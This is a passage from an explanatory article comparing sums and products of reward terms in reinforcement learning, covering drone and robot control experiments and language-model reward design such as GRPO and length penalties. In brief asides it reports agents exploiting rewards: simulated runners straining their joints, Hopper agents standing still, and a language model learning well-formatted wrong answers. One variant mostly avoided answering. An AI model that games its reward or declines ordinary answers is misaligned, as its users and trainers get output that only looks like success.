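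The agent has to estimate J1 and J2 from a limited number of episodes, which biases the weights. Suppose the true value of J1 is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The estimate of 1/J1 then averages 0.67, while the correct value is 0.5. Averaging over more episodes before each update reduces the error but uses more data. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a few large batches with many small ones, which gives an estimate with the low bias of a large batch but uses much less data on average. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the best score then grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

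Other recent work treats the problem more generally, as maximising a function of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. An expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so an SER product is one such function. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to do well even if the function differs somewhat from what the designer specified. They prove that their method approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve. This policy may not be the best one, because a function that is concave in the frequencies usually isn't concave in the policy's parameters.

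*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives an algorithm that handles larger sets of states and actively explores them. At each round, the algorithm uses the gradient of the function as a temporary reward, much as the formula above recalculates its weights. Its guarantee doesn't cover a product of whole-episode returns. The guarantee requires a function that adds up separate contributions from each time step, and a product mixes rewards from different steps. It also requires the temporary reward for a state and action to depend only on how often the agent visits that pair, or a small number of pairs, but the weights in a product depend on each full return.

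Both papers also assume that the gradient is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly. A geometric mean violates this near zero, where its slope is steep, and an untrained agent that hardly ever succeeds at one objective starts there. Lin and colleagues face the same problem when they maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent visits states. They add a constant τ to each state's visit frequency before taking its logarithm, which limits how abruptly the gradient can change to 1/τ.

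A designer could likewise add a floor to each expected return in an SER product. If the returns can reach 100, a floor of 0.1 limits the weight on either term in the geometric mean to about 16, while a floor of 0.001 raises that limit to about 158.

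## Experiments in robot control and simulated movement

Mysore and colleagues developed the floor-and-root formula, published in December 2020, to solve a problem with a small racing drone. They wanted a neural network to fly the drone, but controllers trained on an earlier, additive reward shook the motors until they overheated. In the flight tests, many things changed along with the reward, but the researchers also compared sums and products more directly in a set of simulated tasks.

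### The drone

The drone's controller takes the rotation speeds the pilot asks for and sets the power of four motors about 730 times a second. Neuroflight, a framework built by members of the same research group, trained controllers in simulation. Its reward was the sum of five terms:

- the reduction in the rotation error since the previous step, in degrees per second
- a penalty of 100 times the largest change in any motor's signal, where signals normally run from 0 to 1
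- a bonus of up to 1,000 for using little power while the error is below a threshold
- a penalty of a billion times the amount by which motor signals exceed their maximum
- a penalty of a billion for each motor at zero while the pilot is asking for a rotation

Asking one motor for 1% more than full power therefore reduced the reward by 10 million points, ten thousand times the largest possible bonus. The first term has the same form as a shaping term, so without discounting, its sum over an episode is the first error minus the last, however badly the drone tracks in between. Most of the incentive to track well therefore had to come from the bonus, which treats an error just under the threshold the same as no error.

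Of dozens of agents trained this way, only one was controllable on the real drone. Mysore and colleagues replaced the five terms with the geometric mean of three scores from 0 to 1, for tracking, smoothness and thrust. They then compared their agents with the one Neuroflight agent that could fly and with a PID controller, the standard non-learning method, which they had tuned for the drone:

| Controller | Tracking error in simulation (deg/s) | Tracking error in flight (deg/s) | Current in flight (amps) |
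|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight (sum) | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| New agents (product) | 6.75 | 4.20 | 5.86 |

Training time fell from nearly nine hours to under 50 minutes, and every new agent could fly. The reduction in current is large compared with the standard deviation among the new agents (3.10 amps). The new agents improved on the Neuroflight agent's tracking by 0.99 degrees per second, which is less than their own standard deviation of 1.14.

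The network's inputs changed as well as the reward. The Neuroflight network received only the current error and the change in error. The new network also received the drone's rotation speed, its change in rotation speed and the previous motor signals. Both rewards penalise changes in the motor signals, but the old network lacked the previous signals needed to determine which new signals would count as smooth. That may explain much of the shaking.

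The training exercises changed as well. In each Neuroflight episode, the simulated pilot asked for one rotation speed, held it for a few seconds and returned to zero. Mysore and colleagues used requests that varied continuously, as a human pilot's do, and ended an episode early if the error grew too large. They credit the product with most of the improvement in consistency, but they report no flights that combine the new inputs and exercises with the old reward. The flight results therefore support the changes as a group but don't show how much the product contributed.

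The new agents also tended to favour accurate yaw (turning left and right), sometimes at the expense of roll and pitch. The product couldn't correct this because the tracking score merges the errors on all three axes into one number before the multiplication. The product balances tracking against smoothness and thrust, but balancing the axes against each other would require a separate score for each axis.

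### Sums and products on four simulated tasks

To test the product by itself, Mysore and colleagues used four standard simulated tasks. Two involve running on two legs (HalfCheetah) or four (Ant), and the other two involve swinging a two-part arm (Acrobot) or a single rod (Pendulum) upright. The researchers used three common algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They trained some agents on a sum of the reward terms and others on a product, then scored every agent under both rules.

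The table gives the average score and standard deviation for each group of agents:

| Task and algorithm | Sum test: trained on sum | Sum test: trained on product | Product test: trained on sum | Product test: trained on product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 2273 ± 195 | 1659 ± 161 | 656 ± 40 | 696 ± 23 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1875 ± 374 | 1435 ± 220 | 602 ± 60 | 644 ± 44 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 949 ± 482 | 1260 ± 186 | 234 ± 217 | 606 ± 67 |
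| Ant, DDPG | 1687 ± 285 | 1543 ± 37 | 766 ± 29 | 785 ± 3 |
| Ant, PPO | 362 ± 606 | 198 ± 31 | 303 ± 302 | 563 ± 26 |
| Ant, SAC | 1300 ± 226 | −138 ± 39 | 743 ± 39 | 197 ± 6 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 463 ± 65 | 649 ± 97 | 36 ± 33 | 154 ± 31 |
| Acrobot, PPO | 462 ± 53 | 514 ± 44 | 22 ± 8 | 101 ± 18 |
| Acrobot, SAC | 513 ± 47 | 736 ± 20 | 31 ± 2 | 180 ± 5 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 298 ± 26 | 349 ± 12 | 69 ± 16 | 100 ± 5 |
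| Pendulum, PPO | 287 ± 19 | 312 ± 2 | 76 ± 7 | 76 ± 1 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 416 ± 6 | 405 ± 7 | 120 ± 1 | 116 ± 2 |

Mysore and colleagues report that agents trained on the product varied less in 19 of the 24 comparisons, which matches the table: all six each for HalfCheetah and Ant, three of six for Acrobot and four of six for Pendulum. In 13 of the 19, the standard deviation fell by more than half.

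Dividing each standard deviation by its average score gives almost the same result. Agents trained on the product vary less in 19 of 23 comparisons, leaving out the one with a negative average. The division adjusts for scale, since a group with a lower average can have a lower standard deviation simply because its numbers are smaller.

The 24 comparisons cover only 12 pairs of groups, each compared on both tests, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be. The product agents varied less on both tests in eight pairs, on one test in three pairs, and on neither test in one. Low variation can also mean that agents fail consistently. In Ant, the SAC agents trained on the product varied very little but scored −138 on the sum test, against 1300 for those trained on the sum. As described earlier, Mysore and colleagues trace that failure to the progress score.

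The product agents had higher average scores on the product test in nine of 12 cases, as expected, since they had trained for it. They also had higher average scores on the sum test in six of 12, which is more impressive because they had not trained for it. Mysore and colleagues conclude that the product gave "consistently better results" with PPO, but the PPO agents trained on the product did worse on the sum test in both HalfCheetah and Ant.

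### Exploiting the sum or obeying it

In HalfCheetah, the DDPG agents trained on the product scored 27% lower on the sum test than those trained on the sum, and the PPO agents scored 23% lower. Mysore and colleagues explain that the sum agents exploited the reward by using more energy and pushing more of their joints to the limit to run faster. The extra speed added more to their reward than the penalties subtracted.

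Whether this is exploitation depends on what the designer wanted. If the original reward's hand-tuned weights correctly reflect how much energy use and joint strain matter, the sum agents made a good trade. If the designer wanted a runner that never strains its joints, the weights were wrong, and the agents' behavior revealed the error. The product agents scored only about 6% higher on the product test with DDPG and 7% higher with PPO, so by that measure the sum agents hadn't neglected the other objectives very badly. There was no trade-off with SAC, because the product agents scored higher on both tests.

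Neglect of some reward terms was clearer in Pendulum, where all the agents learned to balance the rod, but some of those trained on the sum ignored the terms for moving slowly and using little torque. The agents trained on the product always satisfied these terms.

### What the comparison isolates

In HalfCheetah, Ant and Pendulum, the sum agents learned from the original reward terms with their tuned weights, while the product agents learned from terms rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling can change how well an algorithm learns, so the lower variation might come from the rescaling rather than the multiplication. Acrobot was the only environment where both groups used the same rescaled terms.

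Acrobot's results differ from the overall pattern. The product agents had higher averages in all six comparisons, including gains on the sum test of 40% with DDPG, 11% with PPO and 44% with SAC, but their results varied less in only three. Acrobot is the cleanest test, and it supports the claim that a product can help agents learn the task. It gives little support to the claim Mysore and colleagues emphasise, that a product makes results more consistent.

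The sum agents in Acrobot reportedly got stuck in local optima, where every small change in behaviour lowers the reward. This may be because an equally weighted sum gives an arm that hangs motionless about half the maximum reward. Two of the four reward terms score how close each part of the arm is to upright, and the other two penalise fast rotation. The motionless arm gets the maximum score on the last two, and risks losing some of that reward by starting to swing. The product gives the same arm almost no reward. The sum agents' very low scores on the product test are consistent with this explanation.

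A designer could also get the arm moving by lowering the weights on the two speed terms. Mysore and colleagues didn't tune the weights in Acrobot, so their result shows that the product beats an untuned sum, but not that it beats the sum with the best weights. The result is still useful, since avoiding tuning is one of the main reasons to use a product.

A stricter comparison would match the additive and multiplicative rules before training. *Self-Harmony* (2025) does this for a language model by approximating its multiplicative reward with a sum for small penalties and using the resulting weights in the additive version. A robot-control comparison would also need enough training runs to judge how much results vary under each rule. Mysore and colleagues trained several agents in each group but don't say how many, and a standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is very uncertain.

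### Fulfillment Priority Logic

Members of the same group later combined value estimates instead of rewards. Fulfillment Priority Logic, the language for robot objectives described earlier, has its own learning algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient. El Mabsout and colleagues built it by modifying DDPG, in which one network estimates an action's expected return and another, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates.

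In Balanced Policy Gradient, the first network estimates a separate return for each objective. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a discounted return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the estimate by 1 − γ rescales it to between 0 and 1. The algorithm combines the rescaled estimates with a geometric mean (p = 0) or a harmonic mean (p = −1), both of which are power means, and applies any priority offsets. It then adjusts the policy to increase the result. An action that lowers one objective's reward now can still score well if it raises that objective's return later. A product of the immediate rewards would not account for that later gain.

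Estimation errors are more dangerous here than in ordinary DDPG. If the network overestimates how well the robot will save energy, that goal looks satisfied and the power mean shifts training toward other goals. To reduce this risk, the algorithm also trains the network on returns from earlier episodes, which tend to be low because the policy was worse then and included random exploration. El Mabsout and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after weakening another mechanism that keeps the estimates stable. After 38,000 steps, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.627 without the extra training and 0.146 with it.

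They also prove a lower limit on the worst objective. If n objectives have a power mean of y, none of them can be below

(n·(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

or y^n for the geometric mean. They say that with two objectives and p = −2, an overall score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.38 on each. The formula actually gives 0.82, and 0.38 is the guarantee for an overall score of 0.5. The choice of p makes surprisingly little difference when the overall score is high. At 0.9, an ordinary average of two objectives already guarantees 0.80 on each, and a geometric mean guarantees 0.81. At 0.5, the average guarantees nothing, while the geometric mean guarantees 0.25.

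### Where the "500%" comes from

El Mabsout and colleagues claim that their algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, has "up to 500%" better sample efficiency than SAC, meaning that it needs far fewer steps of experience. They tested it on Hopper, Pendulum, Reacher (a jointed arm that has to touch a target) and LunarLander (a spacecraft that has to land on a pad), with ten training runs for each algorithm. They counted the steps before an agent's score on the task's original reward passed a set threshold. Using the original reward is a strength of the study, because only the other algorithms trained on it.

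For two tasks, they give these numbers of steps:

| Task | Score to reach | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper | 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

CrossQ is a newer algorithm designed to learn from little experience. Balanced Policy Gradient reached the performance threshold on Pendulum in about half as many steps as CrossQ, and it was the fastest on Reacher. The 500% figure compares Balanced Policy Gradient with SAC, whose results appear only in a chart. In the table, the improvement over CrossQ is 1.8-fold on LunarLander and 2.4-fold on Hopper. Measuring steps to a threshold also favours algorithms that learn quickly at first, and El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that theirs reaches a lower final performance.

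The main test of the logic itself compares training on Hopper with and without it, over ten runs of 48,000 steps. Agents averaged 2,289 on the original reward with the logic and 750 without it. Many of the agents trained without it had learned to stand still for a score of about 1,000. Such an agent scores about 0.00004 out of 1 under the new formula.

The two rewards contain different terms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the power mean. Hopper's original reward gives the robot one point at every step for staying up, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. An agent that stands still for a thousand steps collects a thousand points. The new formula has no reward for staying up, and it scores the speed of each part of the robot's body. Even without multiplication, removing the point for staying up from the original sum might have stopped the agents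 from standing still.

El Mabsout and colleagues don't state exactly which reward the agents without the logic received. If it was the original reward, the comparison changed the terms, their scales and how they were combined at the same time. Their language allows only p at or below 0, but setting p to 1 in the general formula turns the power mean into an equally weighted sum. Training agents with p = 1 and the same terms would have tested the combination rule alone.

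Their small demonstration does isolate the rule, but its setting favours the product. Two objectives start from base scores b0 and b1, and each reduces the other:

f0 = b0·(1 − α·b1) and f1 = b1·(1 − α·b0)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the conflict. With α = 1, the best achievable pairs form the inward-bending curve discussed earlier, √f0 + √f1 = 1, where a sum always picks an extreme. The geometric mean picks (0.25, 0.25). El Mabsout and colleagues remark that the sum then acts more like "or" than "and". This is true when the conflict is strong, but with α below 0.5 the sum also does best by raising both base scores to 1, where each objective ends up at 1 − α.

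### Earlier products and the claim to be first

In 2020, Mysore and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to propose multiplying reward terms as a deliberate design choice to improve learning, although other researchers were already multiplying them. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks from 2018, provides a tolerance function that converts a measurement into a score, which is 1 within a target range and falls as the measurement moves away from that range.

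*Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) multiplies two scores to reward a hopping robot. One is 1 if the body is at least 0.7 high and 0 otherwise, and the other rises linearly with forward speed until it reaches 1 at a speed of 2. A robot moving at half the target speed therefore gets 0.5 if its body is high enough and 0 if it isn't. The reward for a HalfCheetah works the same way, but requires a body angle of at most 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) and has a target speed of 10. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a walking reward as roughly a height score times a speed score, and a flipping reward as roughly height times rotation.

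When one factor can only be 0 or 1, the product works as a switch. Here, it is equivalent to rewarding speed only while the robot is up. The robot can't trade a little height for a little speed, so there is no Cobb–Douglas trade-off rate that depends on the exponents and changes with the factors' current values. In the drone reward, by contrast, all three scores vary continuously and the agent has to balance them.

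Mysore and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore wrong if it means that nobody had multiplied reward terms before. It may hold in a narrower sense, since they presented the product as a general replacement for the sum and compared the two across several tasks and algorithms. In 2025, El Mabsout and colleagues called their work the first nonlinear rule for combining objectives designed explicitly for continuous control. That is hard to reconcile with the group's own drone reward, unless the claim covers only rules that combine value estimates.

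Products are also used in rewards with many more factors. The documentation for MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, a simulated walking task, describes a reward that multiplies scores for posture, speed, energy and gait. The gait score is itself a product of five scores, for the direction of the torso and head, the turn and tilt of the pelvis, and the height of the feet. The reward therefore has at least eight factors, and no root is taken of their product. With eight factors, the reward is 0.43 if each is 0.9 and 0.17 if each is 0.8. Five of the eight concern gait, and all have an exponent of 1, so a designer who wanted gait to count as much as speed would have to take the fifth root of the gait score.

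### Penalties for legged robots

A legged robot's reward usually has to discourage many faults, such as jerky joint motion, high torques and stumbling. If the designer subtracts penalties for these faults from the reward for walking, the total can turn negative, which creates the incentive to crash discussed earlier. Suppose that at each step an untrained robot earns 0.2 for the task and incurs penalties of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, its return is −300 if it stays up for 1,000 steps, but only −3 if it ends the episode by falling after ten.

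The designer can avoid this by multiplying the task reward by an exponential of the penalties:

R = r_task × exp(−c·P)

where P is the sum of the penalties and c is a positive number. As long as the task reward isn't negative, the total can't be either. With c = 1, the same untrained robot earns about 0.12 per step, so staying up for 1,000 steps brings 121 and falling after ten brings 1.2.

This form also makes the penalties matter more as training progresses. An increase of 0.1 in P always removes about 10% of the reward. That is very little while the robot can hardly walk, but the amount removed grows 4.5 times as the task reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The robot first learns to walk and then has a growing reason to walk gently, much as in the two-stage curriculum of Freitag and colleagues, but without a switch between stages. However, a robot with no task reward has no reason to avoid the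 penalties. One that can't yet walk may thrash about, which is harmless in a simulation but could break a real machine.

### Imitating recorded movement

Designers of simulated characters use both products and sums of reward terms. The reward in *Unified Simulation, Perception, and Generation of Human Behavior* is a product of four imitation scores. *GPC* (2026), a system for training characters on large collections of movement, uses a weighted sum of five scores: 0.5 for joint positions, 0.3 for joint rotations, 0.2 for the height of the body, and 0.1 each for two kinds of joint velocity.

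If each score runs from 0 to 1, a character that performs every movement correctly but in the wrong place can lose the whole position score and still get 0.7 out of 1.2, or 58% of the maximum. A product would give it almost nothing, which could be a disadvantage early in training, when a character that has drifted out of place still needs to learn from the movements it gets right. *GPC* describes its reward without comparing it with a product, so continued use of the sum isn't evidence that the sum works better.

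### Two sets of rewards for one robot arm

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, offers a more recent comparison because its developers replaced all its rewards. *Meta-World* (2019) describes rewards that use tolerance scores with long tails, so an arm far from its target still gets a small score. The developers combine many of these scores with the Hamacher product, an "and" from fuzzy logic:

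H(x, y) = x·y / (x + y − x·y)

The Hamacher product in Meta-World's newer rewards ranks outcomes exactly as the harmonic mean does, since 1/H = 1/x + 1/y − 1, so it isn't a Cobb–Douglas product despite its name. It penalizes imbalance more than the plain product, which gives 0.09 to both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3), while the Hamacher product gives them 0.10 and 0.18. These rewards also don't contradict the 2020 claim to be first, because the original Meta-World paper used an older set, and *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) cites the version with the new rewards as a 2021 paper.

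McLean and colleagues trained agents on the old and new rewards, with ten runs for each setting. For three algorithms that learn many tasks at once, the success rates were:

| Algorithm | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
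| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The new rewards helped in every case, but McLean and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to multiplying the reward terms. In one task, the old reward ran from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the new one runs from 0 to 10. The new rewards also keep returns similar from task to task, which they think helped the agents' networks estimate values accurately. They measured the error in those estimates for one algorithm, and it was much lower with the new rewards.

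The meta-learning experiments, in which an agent practises on some tasks and then has to adapt quickly to new ones, support this explanation. The algorithm MAML did about equally well with the old and new rewards. In the version tested, the learning signal stays moderate in size whatever the scale of the rewards. RL², whose network takes the raw rewards as an input, did much worse with the old rewards. If the new rewards had helped mainly because of their shape, MAML should have benefited too. The evidence is limited because both algorithms did fairly poorly on new tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear.

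The scale of the rewards may also explain part of the drone results. Neuroflight's value estimates had to cover penalties in the billions alongside a tracking term worth a few points, while the new reward stayed between 0 and 1. Adding the same three scores instead of multiplying them would have had the same advantage.

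## Products of rewards in language model training

A language model usually receives its reward once, after writing a whole answer. Multiplying reward terms at each step is then the same as multiplying them at the end of an episode, and a negative reward doesn't give the model an incentive to stop early, as it would for a robot. The scores are a harder problem because many scores for text have no natural zero, unlike a robot's speed.

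### Scores without a zero

Developers score answers in two main ways. They can write a program that checks something definite, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. For qualities like helpfulness, they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

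P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The scores can be negative and have no upper limit. Only the difference between them affects the prediction, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

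A product of such scores is meaningless because moving a term's zero can change which answer has the higher product. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 2 on both. The product favours B, but adding 3 to both harmlessness scores makes it favour A without changing any prediction. A difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the scores have a meaningful unit but an arbitrary zero. Under Tyson's conditions, that is a reason to add the scores rather than multiply them.

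Pass/fail checks don't have this problem. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, the product is 1 only when the answer passes every check, which is a logical AND. *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, uses this kind of reward. The reward is 1 if the model reasons and answers in the language of the question, follows the required format and gets the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Positive exponents don't change a score of 0 or 1, so a designer can't make one check matter more than another without giving partial credit for a failed check.

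### Turning scores into probabilities

Wang and colleagues make reward-model scores safe to multiply by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. For property i, the probability that people would prefer the new answer is

p_i = σ(r_i − r_i,ref)

where r_i,ref is the reference answer's score. The unknown constant is in both scores, so it cancels. The reward is the sum of the logarithms:

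u = log p1 + log p2 + … + log pK = log(p1 × p2 × … × pK)

This is the logarithm of a Cobb–Douglas product with every exponent equal to 1. An answer counts as "good" on a property if people would prefer it to the reference. If these judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every property.

The logarithm suits the way developers train these models. They maximise the average reward minus γ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. For this objective, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

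(original probability) × exp(u/γ) = (original probability) × (p1 × p2 × … × pK)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, training is equivalent to sampling answers from the original model and keeping each one with the probability that it is good on every criterion. A smaller γ raises the product to a higher power, which favours the best answers more strongly.

Adding the raw scores also produces a product in this formula, but of odds instead of probabilities. If an answer beats the reference with probability p, then exp(r − r_ref) is the odds, p/(1 − p). In Wang and colleagues' example, one answer beats the references with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 for the first and about 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the two answers tie under the raw sum. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the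 first answer's product is 1.8 times as large.

Odds have no upper limit, so an excellent score on one property can make up for almost any failure on another. Raising an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its odds by about 10 but the probability itself by only about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so a rule based on odds would strongly reward a difference that may be noise.

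Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that judgements of the properties are independent. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being judged good on each of two properties. The product is 25%, but if the same people approve of it on both, the chance that it is judged good on both is 50%. This correlation can't be determined from reward models trained on separate properties, because each predicts judgements of only one property.

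The experiments used Anthropic's human preference data, which has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained the reward models on half of the data and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the other half. The reference score for harmlessness was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers from the original model and used the 85th percentile of their scores.

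A larger reward model that wasn't used in training scored the results. At every strength of the KL penalty, the transformed rewards improved both properties more than the plain sum did. The plain sum usually did badly on one of the two, and got worse as the model moved further from the original. The log-sigmoid also helped when the researchers trained on just one property, so some of the gain comes from diminishing returns within each reward. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from combining the rewards as a logical AND.

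### A threshold and a logarithm

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, find two faults in adding rewards. A sum can hide a dangerously low score behind good scores on other properties. It also values improvements to a score that is already satisfactory as much as improvements to one that is unacceptable. Their remedy borrows from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are extremely valuable when scarce and worth little more once plentiful. They transform a reward r before adding it to the others:

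- above a threshold τ, the transformed reward is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- at or below τ, it is β·(r − τ)

γ controls how quickly returns diminish (it is unrelated to the KL penalty), and β sets the penalty for falling below the threshold. If every reward is above its threshold and every γ is 1, the sum is the logarithm of the product of the terms (r_i − τ_i + 1). This product is a Cobb–Douglas function with shifted zero points, like the Stone–Geary function.

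The version they tested is further from a product. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and left the helpfulness reward unchanged, and they chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by searching over settings. With these values, raising harmlessness from −3 to −2 adds 2 to the total reward, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.22.

Both the language model and the reward models were versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and the data again came from Anthropic. A larger Gemma model compared the answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table includes two variants that each remove one part of the transformation. The win rates exclude ties.

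| Setting | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No diminishing returns above it (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The judge preferred the full transformation on harmlessness in about 34% of all comparisons and the plain sum in about 11%, and the rest were ties. Most of this improvement seems to come from the penalty. The logarithm, which is the part of the formula closest to a Cobb–Douglas product, contributed least. Without it, the model was a little less harmless and a little more helpful, and the average of the two win rates hardly changed. With the logarithm alone, the model mostly avoided answering.

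The failure with β = 1 is also hard to explain from the formula, which never rewards an increase in harmlessness more than the plain sum does. An unlucky training run may have caused it. The reported standard errors, about 0.01, are roughly what 2,000 test prompts would give, so they probably don't include differences between runs.

The comparison with the plain sum isn't quite fair, either, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned their transformation but left the sum equally weighted. A sum with double the weight on harmlessness would have been a useful extra test. And by Wang and colleagues' argument, the zero point can shift from prompt to prompt, so a fixed threshold of 0 has no consistent meaning. A workshop version (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results, with the caution that they come from a model far smaller than the leading ones.

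### What a strict AND costs

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

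Suppose an answer has to pass three independent checks, and the model passes each one 30% of the time. With a strict AND, an answer earns a reward with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. A group of eight answers contains at least one rewarded answer with probability 1 − 0.973^8, or about 20%. In the other 80% of groups, every reward is zero and the computing time is wasted. Getting at least one rewarded answer in 90% of groups would require 85 answers per prompt.

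When one answer in eight earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, whether it passed two checks or none.

This example is pessimistic because it assumes the three checks are independent. If the same answers tend to pass all three, a group is more likely to contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, and the chance reaches 94% when the checks always agree. The problem also shrinks as the model improves. With independent checks and a 90% pass rate on each, the chance is about 92%.

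A designer can get more signal by adding the checks, or by making only one of them essential. Let c1 be correctness and c2 and c3 the other two checks, each 0 or 1, with the same 30% pass rates:

| Reward | Groups of eight with unequal rewards | Reward for a wrong answer that passes the other checks |
|---|---|---|
| c1 × c2 × c3 | 20% | 0 |
| c1 × (1 + c2 + c3)/3 | 94% | 0 |
| (c1 + c2 + c3)/3 | 99.8% | 0.67 |

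The middle rule keeps most of the sum's signal without rewarding wrong answers. *TritonRL* (2025), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, similarly gives a reward equal to a weighted sum of correctness and speed, but only if the code is valid. The rule still depends on the model answering correctly often enough. If only one answer in a thousand is correct, fewer than 1% of groups contain a correct one.

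Adding reward terms together remains common. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calls a weighted sum the standard way to combine several rewards in GRPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, was also trained with a sum, which combined an accuracy reward with a smaller reward for correct format. Early in training, the format reward gives the model something to learn from when all its answers are wrong, but it can also teach the model to produce well-formatted wrong answers.

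### When the model can shorten its way to a reward

Length is a good test of the choice between a sum and a product, because a model can always write less. Training often makes answers longer without making them much better. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare R + λ·S with R × S, where R is the reward for the task, S is a score that falls with length and λ is a weight. Their length score is

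S = 1/(1 + α·(length/average length in the group))

With α = 1, an answer half the average length gets a length score of 0.67, and one twice the average gets 0.33. Because this score multiplies the task reward, the longer answer needs twice the task reward to earn the same product. Li and colleagues choose α so that the length penalty doesn't make the algorithm discourage good answers.

In their experiments, adding the length score made the task reward fall at every value of λ they tried, as the models quickly learned to write less. With the product, the task reward kept rising. A smaller λ didn't fix the sum, partly because of how the advantage is calculated. If all eight answers are wrong, they have the same R, so their rewards differ only by λ·S. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so the shortest wrong answer gets the same advantage whether λ is 1 or 0.01. The product gives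 all eight answers a reward of 0, so it doesn't favor any of them.

The same cancellation weakens Li and colleagues' claim that multiplying the length score by R keeps length control weak when task rewards are low. The claim holds for the reward before normalisation. But if every answer in a group has a task reward of 0.2, the division also removes the 0.2, and the pressure towards brevity is as strong as it would be at 1. Multiplying by R still limits this pressure when task rewards differ within a group or are exactly zero.

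Li and colleagues also compared their method with other ways of limiting length. The table gives scores on two sets of maths problems after 800 training steps, with the average length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| Method | AIME 2024 score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
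| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| "Efficiently", λ = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| "Efficiently", λ = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues' product | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The rival methods with length control are also products, so these results don't show that multiplication works better than other ways of combining rewards. "Efficiently" subtracts a length penalty only from correct answers. When R is 0 or 1, R minus a penalty that applies only at R = 1 equals R × (1 − penalty). The token limit works the same way. The table compares different length scores inside a product, and a poor choice of score can reduce performance on MATH500 by more than 25 points.

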